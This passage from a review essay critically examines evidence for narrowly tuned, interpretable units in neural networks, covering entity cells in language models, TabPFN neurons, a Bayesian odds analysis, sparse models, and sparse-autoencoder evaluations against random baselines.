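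Their method gives the model short prompts that end in the entity's name and vary in what comes before it, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They record every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and convert it to a standardised value, $z$, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then score each neuron by

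$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if its activation is far from its usual level and hardly changes from one prompt to the next. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about half a million such neurons, 99 per cent of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, compared with the 21 per cent expected if the candidates were spread evenly across layers. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies the entity early and looks up the facts later. They note that the model's architecture does not impose this pattern, since they ranked the neurons of all layers together.

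However, the score may favour early layers. Only the words before the name vary between prompts, and a model's first layers have had little opportunity to combine the name with those words. A neuron there will tend to have nearly the same activation in every prompt, which gives it a better score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same score picked out deeper and more widely scattered neurons in the models from other families.

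### Suppressing and activating the cells

To test whether a candidate cell matters, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. Suppressing the Obama cell with a factor of −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidates, suppression substantially reduced recall of the cell's own entity without disrupting the model in general. The researchers call these cells trustworthy.

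They also describe the result as evidence that the cells are necessary, which goes too far. Ordinary ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, but multiplying it by −3 makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual pattern at three times the strength. Suppose the right answer gets a score of 2 from the cell and 10 from the rest of the network, and the best wrong answer gets 8. Without the cell, the right answer still scores higher, 10 to 8. With the cell at −3, the right answer's score falls to 4, and the model picks the wrong answer. A cell can therefore pass the suppression test even if the model would answer correctly without it.

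The second test asked whether activating an entity's cell would let the model answer a question that did not name the entity. The researchers took questions such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with "X". At the position of the X, they set the model's internal state to the average for all entities, then activated one entity's cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

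The researchers had two questions about the entity for each of the 131 trustworthy cells, 262 in total. For the comparison, they used only the 109 questions on which the model met this standard when given the actual name.

| What the researchers put at the position of the X | Questions with a correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| The average for all entities | 1.8% (2 of 109) |
| The average, plus another entity's cell | 1.8% (2 of 109) |
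| The average, plus the right entity's cell | 63.3% (69 of 109) |

This is a large effect for one neuron among half a million. The 109 questions concerned 79 entities, and a single cell was enough for 41 of them. Using several cells added only one more. By another criterion, which compares the probability of the answer with its probability when the name is present, a single cell was enough for 74 of the 131 entities.

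For each entity, the researchers tried nine activation strengths for the cell and kept the one that worked best. The strengths ranged from 1 to 200 times the difference between the cell's usual value for that entity and the average. The researchers acknowledge that this can make the result look better than it is, but luck alone can't explain it. If each of the nine tries had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, only about 15 per cent of questions would succeed at least once. A more serious problem is that activating a cell at many times its natural strength shows what it can do, but not what it does when the model reads the name.

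The scoring is also generous, and Yona and colleagues concede that the results may partly reflect priming. If the Obama cell only made words associated with Obama more likely, "Michelle" could appear among the top five answers to a question about his spouse even if the model had not retrieved whom he married. The wrong-cell control doesn't exclude this, because another entity's cell would prime other words. A better test would use questions whose answers are not commonly associated with the name.

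### Does an entity cell respond to one entity?

Neither the two tests nor the score that selected the cell measures what else activates it. Suppose one neuron has an average $z$ of 10 for every famous name, and another has an average of 9 for Paris and 0 for all other names, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. For Paris, the general neuron scores 10²/0.5 = 200 and the specific one scores 9²/0.5 = 162, so the method would choose the general neuron as the Paris cell.

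The published list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B shows that this did not happen on a large scale. A detector of famous names would come first for many entities, but the 200 entities have 197 different cells. The three cells that serve two entities each are informative:

| Cell | Entities | Passed the suppression test? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 7726 | Japan; Empire of Japan | Both |
| Layer 2, neuron 10473 | Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | Both |
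| Layer 2, neuron 17460 | Troy; Helen of Troy | Troy only |

Japan and the Empire of Japan might count as one entity under two names, but a city and a football club can't, nor can a city and a woman. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activation at the end of the name, so a neuron that responds to the word "Madrid" would produce the same result. Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word but have different cells, so in at least that case the model's candidate cells distinguish entities that the last word does not.

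There is other good evidence that these neurons respond to entities and not just to strings of letters. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron, as did acronym variants of FBI and the name of Paris in several scripts. After Alibaba trained the model further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same neuron. These results establish invariance, as the seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston did, but they don't show whether each neuron responds to only one entity.

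Localist theory allows a unit to respond to more than one thing, as the "blue" unit that responds to "blur" illustrates. In his 2017 summary, Bowers reports that in a larger model of reading, with one unit for each of about 30,000 words, each unit responds to about 50 words. By this standard, the Madrid cell could respond to the football club and still stand for the city, provided the city activates it more. But Yona and colleagues rank neurons for each entity, which doesn't show which entity activates a given neuron most. To test whether the Obama cell stands for Obama, a researcher would record its activation on the other 199 names and on a large sample of ordinary text, and check whether Obama activates it most and by how much.

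Yona and colleagues list as a limitation that they used two prompts per entity, which can make results for single entities unstable. The standard deviation of two values can be tiny by coincidence. A neuron with $z$ values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about 1,800, while one with values of 20 and 24 scores 242, although the second responds far more strongly. Some such coincidences are likely among half a million neurons, and they may be one reason why 69 of the 200 candidates failed the suppression test.

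### Entity cells in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same procedure on four models from other families. They counted how many of the 200 entities had a cell that passed the suppression test, how many of those cells could restore knowledge when activated, and how often variants of a name led to the same cell.

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, restored knowledge | Same cell for variants of a name |
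|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In Llama and Mistral, 5 of 200 entities had a cell that passed both tests. OLMo did best, but suppressing its Obama cell also affected recall about Trump, so the damage was not specific to Obama. In Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family as Qwen2.5, the comparison between Obama and Trump was too noisy to be clear, so the researchers present a cleaner one between London and Paris. They describe the evidence for this model as weaker.

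The abstract claims that candidates cluster in early layers in all seven models, but in an appendix the researchers describe the distributions for the four models above as typically broader and deeper. They suggest that Qwen's training data may explain the difference. A large language model can evidently store facts about famous people without entity cells that this method can find. The method looks for one neuron at a time, so a model that spread each entity over a few dozen neurons would appear to have few or no entity cells.

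### A search in a model of tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a network trained to make predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave it hospital records from an emergency department and had it predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, a critical outcome and admission. They compared the activations of TabPFN's 2,304 neurons with the diagnostic codes that doctors had assigned to the patients, treating each code as a concept.

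For each code, they rank the neurons by the mutual information between their activations and the code. If a share $p$ of all neurons has at least as much mutual information with the code as a given neuron, that neuron's surprisal for the code is $-\ln p$. Its selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. For example, a neuron with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three codes has a selectivity of 6/8 = 0.75 for the first.

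The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found in TabPFN was 0.73, for a neuron they matched with congenital malformations in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care. This result was statistically significant, as was the selectivity of 0.62 for a neuron matched with transport accidents. The best neurons for the other two tasks had selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30, which were not significant. Knauer and Rodner conclude that TabPFN has some moderately selective neurons, but they report finding none that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

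Even "moderately selective" may be too strong, because both measures depend on rank. The top-ranked neuron for each code gets the maximum surprisal of ln 2,304 = 7.74, however little information it carries about the code. The congenital malformation neuron has a surprisal of 6.13, which means it ranked fifth for that code, so four other neurons carried at least as much information about malformations. By the same calculation, the transport accident neuron ranked seventh.

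The neurons' names are also uncertain. Among patients with the matching code, the input features most closely associated with the malformation neuron's activation were previous stays in intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid. This pattern fits a neuron for seriously ill patients at least as well as one for congenital malformations. For the transport accident neuron, Knauer and Rodner suggest that a high urgency rating and low blood oxygen may be signs of a chest injury from an accident, but the same signs would fit pneumonia. Their measures also capture only associations, so they don't show whether TabPFN uses these neurons to make its predictions.

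### Which steps the studies support

The studies support different steps of the inference from narrow tuning.

| Study | Step 1: few inputs | Step 2: one kind of thing | Step 3: narrow units are the describable ones | Step 4: tuning explains behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues, list memory | Tested on every single word; "k" units respond to 10% | Yes, for letters | Half: letter units are describable, but so are the "anything but v" units | Predicts which words fail, but the most selective units matter least |
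| Object detectors | Not established | Only for the strongest images | Not tested | Not tested by the top-60 method |
| Number units | No, they respond broadly | Yes, for singular or plural | Counts against it | Yes, over long distances |
| Multimodal neurons | Partly | Partly; several forms of one concept, with relatives | Not tested | Not settled by the cells' responses |
| Yona and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Not tested on other entities | Partly; names in several forms, but three shared cells | Not tested | Yes for many entities, under strong intervention |
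| Yona and colleagues, other families | Not tested on other entities | Weak | Not tested | Weak, strongest in OLMo |
| Knauer and Rodner, TabPFN | No near-exclusive unit | Moderate association in two of four tasks | Not tested | Not tested |

The letter units' selectivity is very well documented, but their importance is doubtful. Many of the entity cells strongly affect Qwen2.5-7B's answers, though nobody has measured how selective they are. The best candidate for a unit that is both selective and important is unit 152 in the small memory network, the less selective of that network's two "i" units.

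## How much evidence narrow tuning provides

The inference from narrow tuning to interpretability can fail at every step, but narrow tuning could still be useful evidence. Similarly, a fever doesn't prove that a patient has malaria, because many other illnesses cause fevers, but it makes malaria more likely. A doctor who knows how common fevers are among other patients can calculate by how much. In the same way, we can calculate how much narrow tuning raises the probability that a unit is interpretable if we know how common narrow tuning is among uninterpretable units.

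### The odds calculation

Let $M$ mean that a unit is monosemantic and $N$ that it is narrowly tuned. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(M \mid N)}{P(\text{not } M \mid N)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(N \mid M)}{P(N \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common narrow tuning is among monosemantic units with how common it is among all other units.

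Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of units are monosemantic. The odds that a unit is monosemantic, before anyone looks at its tuning, are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that 90 per cent of monosemantic units are narrow. If 10 per cent of the other units are narrow, the likelihood ratio is 9, the odds rise to 2.25, and the probability that a narrow unit is monosemantic is 2.25/3.25, or 69 per cent. The table gives the result for 1,000 units under three assumptions about the percentage of other units that are narrow.

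| Share of other units that are narrow | Narrow and monosemantic | Narrow but not monosemantic | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a narrow unit is monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 9 | 69% |
| 60% | 180 | 480 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 180 | 720 | 1 | 20% |

Monosemantic units are equally likely to be narrow in every row, but the probability that a narrow unit is monosemantic falls from 69 per cent to 20. Reports of striking units are mainly evidence that units with a clear meaning are often narrow. To find out how often other units are narrow, researchers have to sample units at random and keep the ones that nobody can describe.

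The probability that a narrowly tuned unit is monosemantic also depends on how common monosemantic units are. If they made up 2 per cent of all units, a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the probability to only about 16 per cent.

Researchers usually report correlations, which are related to the likelihood ratio. In the example, the correlation between being narrow and being monosemantic is 0.73 in the top row, 0.25 in the middle row and 0 in the bottom row. A correlation near zero in a random sample would mean that narrow tuning barely changes the odds that a unit is monosemantic.

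### Does rarity predict interpretability?

The most direct measurement comes from image networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) showed online workers nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs belonged with the strong set. Guessing would be right half the time. About 30 people judged each of 767 units from nine models. The study found no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations were and how well people did on the task.

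By this measure, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the test covers only the extremes of a unit's range. The strongly activating photographs all came from the unit's top 200, out of about 1.3 million. Even arbitrary mixtures of BERT's numbers looked coherent at their extremes, so broad and narrow units may both pass such a test. Narrow units could have an advantage in a test that covered the whole range.

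Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with a program that judges how similar two images look. Its unit scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, and interpretability also depended on a layer's position and width. Comparing these scores with activation frequency on this scale would now be easy, although the program uses the same extreme images as the workers did.

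The choice of selectivity measure may also hide a relation between selectivity and a unit's other properties. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bowers's department, found that the commonly used measures give many units scores near the bottom or top of the scale. If most units score near the maximum, their scores can't predict much about how they differ.

The evidence from language models is more favourable to narrow tuning but less direct. The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 models are rarely active and usually interpretable, but they make up only 1 to 5 per cent of all neurons. Calculating the odds also requires knowing how many of the other neurons are rarely active, and how many of those have no clear interpretation.

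Gurnee and colleagues also examined the distribution of each neuron's input before the activation function. For most neurons it was close to a normal distribution. For universal neurons, most values were negative, with a long tail of very high ones, as one would expect if the neuron detected a specific feature.

The shape of a neuron's input distribution is more informative than how often the neuron fires. Suppose the input is normally distributed and centred two standard deviations below zero because training gave the neuron a negative bias. The input will be positive on only 2.3 per cent of tokens, though the neuron may be responding to a blend of hundreds of weak influences that no description would fit. Changing the bias changes how often the neuron fires but not the shape of the distribution. However, the shape doesn't establish whether a neuron is monosemantic, because a neuron that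 responds to four unrelated rare features would also have a long tail.

Some of the link between rarity and interpretability in language models probably comes from neurons that respond to a single word, which are narrow and very easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues found that these were the most common type of universal neuron and that most were in the first two layers. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a walk-through of OpenAI's scoring of GPT-2, notes that scores were generally low and fell with depth. If single-word neurons account for much of the link, narrow tuning is better evidence of interpretability in early layers than in later ones.

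### Making units sparser

If narrow units tend to be interpretable, training a network to have narrower units might make it easier to understand. OpenAI trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one, and reported that this improved the scores of its neuron descriptions.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small language model that keeps only the strongest neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. The paper tests 100 randomly sampled neurons. GPT-4o mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. The sparse model's score was 43 per cent higher than that of a dense model matched for loss, which implies a score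 of about 0.61 for the loss-matched model.

This is a large difference, and because the neurons were sampled at random, it doesn't depend on a few well-chosen ones. But the test is easier for neurons that rarely activate. Suppose a neuron activates only on texts about pizza, which are one text in 2,000, and its description is "food", which fits one text in 20. All ten active texts will fit the description, but on average only half a text out of the ten silent ones will, so the description sorts 97.5 per cent of the texts correctly. In ordinary text, however, the neuron would activate on only one in 100 of the texts that fit the description.

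For comparison, suppose another neuron is active on half of all texts, and its description fits three quarters of all texts, including every one on which the neuron is active. The neuron is then active on two thirds of the texts the description fits, yet the description scores only 75 per cent. Some of the gap between the sparse and dense models could come from this effect.

The test can also give high scores to neurons that respond to a mixture of subjects. A neuron that responds equally to two unrelated subjects will score 75 per cent if the description mentions only one (five of the ten active texts and all ten silent ones), which is higher than the dense model's average. It can score perfectly if the description mentions both. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports another problem, which is that structural shortcuts in evaluation data make it possible to score an explanation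 without reading it.

Interpretability can also improve without greater sparsity. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), subtitled "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", uses OpenAI's scoring method with a smaller model as the examiner. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) introduces a redesigned model, CRATE. Its neurons got higher and steadier scores than GPT-2's at a range of sizes, although two of the scoring methods relied heavily on each neuron's strongest examples.

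Researchers can also train a network so that most of its weights are zero. A unit in such a network need not be narrowly tuned, but it has few inputs to examine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron that fires mostly on numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. An automated procedure found a separate description for each weight, and these fell into groups such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who knew only the neuron's tuning would call it a digit detector and miss this structure.

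A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models had such descriptions, compared with almost none in dense models. The paper also claims that the great majority of all parameters can be explained, but that includes the zero weights, which are trivial to explain. The models are small, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds in larger ones.

### Random networks and random directions

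Sparse autoencoders force narrowness on their latents most directly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders that have 64 latents for every number in the activation vector and allow exactly 32 latents to be active on each token. If the vector has 512 numbers, there are 32,768 latents, and the average latent is active on one token in 1,024. The designer's settings determine that average before the autoencoder processes any text.

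Most latents will therefore be narrow whether or not they are monosemantic, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. If 99 per cent of monosemantic latents and 95 per cent of the others are narrow, learning that a latent is narrow raises the probability that it is monosemantic from 20 per cent to only 20.7 per cent. Some latents are active more rarely than others, but greater rarity isn't always evidence of interpretability. Almost none of the ultra-rare latents that Bricken and colleagues found were interpretable.

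Heap and colleagues tested how much evidence high interpretability scores provide. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random numbers in place of the trained weights. In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder with fuzzing, a test from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). One language model writes a description of the latent. A model is then given texts with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In the largest model they tested, the results for the trained network and the randomised ones overlapped, while the control was near chance.

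The descriptions of latents from random networks may be accurate. A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into much the same pattern of numbers each time, so a latent can respond to that word and be narrow and monosemantic. But its description covers only the input text, and gives no information about what the network has learned to compute.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. Entropy is 0 bits if all of the activation falls on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. By this measure, the latents that depended on learning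 were less tied to a single word.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data whose features they knew. The data had 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 features present at a time on average. They trained four types of autoencoder on it, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. When all the features were equally common, three of the types reproduced about two thirds of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other three types found 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features found were among the most common.

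On average, the latents of the unsuccessful autoencoders were active about as rarely as the real features. A researcher who checked only how narrowly the latents were tuned would have seen nothing wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues then moved to real activations, mainly from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept either the encoder (which reads latents from activations) or the decoder (which writes latents back into activations) at or near its random starting values. One test measured how well researchers could edit a fact by changing latents, such as by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still said that Parisians speak French. The table gives results for two autoencoder designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which limit the number of active latents in different ways.

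| Autoencoder | Variance reproduced (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

BatchTopK scored 0.90 on automated interpretability when fully trained and 0.88 when its decoder stayed near its random start. The version with a random encoder is the most relevant to tuning, because training can adjust the threshold at which each latent becomes active but not the direction it responds to. Its latents are rarely active simply because the threshold is high, yet about 30 per cent of them scored above 0.7.

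### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Neither team claims that sparse autoencoders fail. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

A defender can also point to comparisons that favour trained networks. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork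 need not be rare in games. On this account, random networks do well on language because the text supplies the sparse structure.

The random baselines were also partly trained. The one that came closest to the fully trained autoencoders had a fully trained encoder, and its decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline may therefore have learned much of what it would have learned with full training. The baselines with completely random components did clearly worse at reproducing activations and editing facts. So Korznikov and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the tests than against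 the autoencoders.

A defender might also say that forced sparsity was meant to raise the share of units that are monosemantic, not to be evidence about individual latents. Suppose that sparse training raises the share from 20 to 60 per cent. Any latent then has a 60 per cent chance of being monosemantic, and the fact that it fires rarely doesn't change that chance. This seems the best way to understand what a sparsity penalty does, but it means that the share has to be measured by something other than sparsity. Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings, in which latents scored far better than neurons, are evidence of this kind. To rule out what Heap and colleagues found, the same raters would also need to rate latents from a random network.

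### Tests that add what tuning lacks

Asking someone to predict a unit's activations on new inputs is a better test than looking at its strongest examples, if the inputs cover the unit's whole range. Otherwise a few extreme values can dominate the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 5 out of 1,000 tokens, 1 on another 100, and zero on the rest. A description that predicts the 5 strong activations perfectly and zero everywhere else has a correlation of 0.92 with the neuron, although it misses two thirds of the total activation.

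Bau Lab reports that OpenAI's scores were more encouraging when the test combined a neuron's strongest examples with random text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applies this kind of prediction test to image networks. It describes each neuron by a weighted set of concepts, because treating a neuron as simply on or off discards information.

A low score can also result from a poor description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* argues that the usual procedure mixes up the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent. OpenAI found that average scores rose when it used larger models to write the descriptions, and that even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. This matters especially for broad units. A language model that sees only examples that strongly activate a neuron is unlikely to work out that its activation follows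 a wave, so the neuron would get a low score even though a formula describes it exactly.

Measuring precision as well as recall reveals whether a description is too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues that predicting activations token by token favours recall. For example, if a neuron activates on "stop" only in certain contexts, the description "stop" can still score well, even though it predicts activity wherever the word appears. EleutherAI's alternative, detection, asks a language model whether a whole passage contains the feature. Detection is easier and, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, about 150 times cheaper, so testers can use many more texts, including ones in which the word appears but the neuron does not activate. The audit that found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident descriptions tested for errors of both precision and recall.

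Better predictions of a unit's activity still don't show how the unit affects the network's output. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of what activates a neuron, acknowledges that the neuron's effect on the output is a separate question, and answering it requires an intervention. When Martin removed units, he found that a unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly associated with its importance for that class. Units were rarely most important for the class they were most selective for.

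Properties other than narrowness may better indicate how important a unit is. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly increased the models' loss, and that those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Over 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal from one stage of training to the next.

Researchers can also start from a model's output and work back to the neurons that caused it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used gradients to do this for neurons in the feed-forward layers. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. On questions that required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state,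 and changing those neurons' activity changed the answer. This method doesn't require the neurons to be narrowly tuned, because it selects them by their effect on the output.
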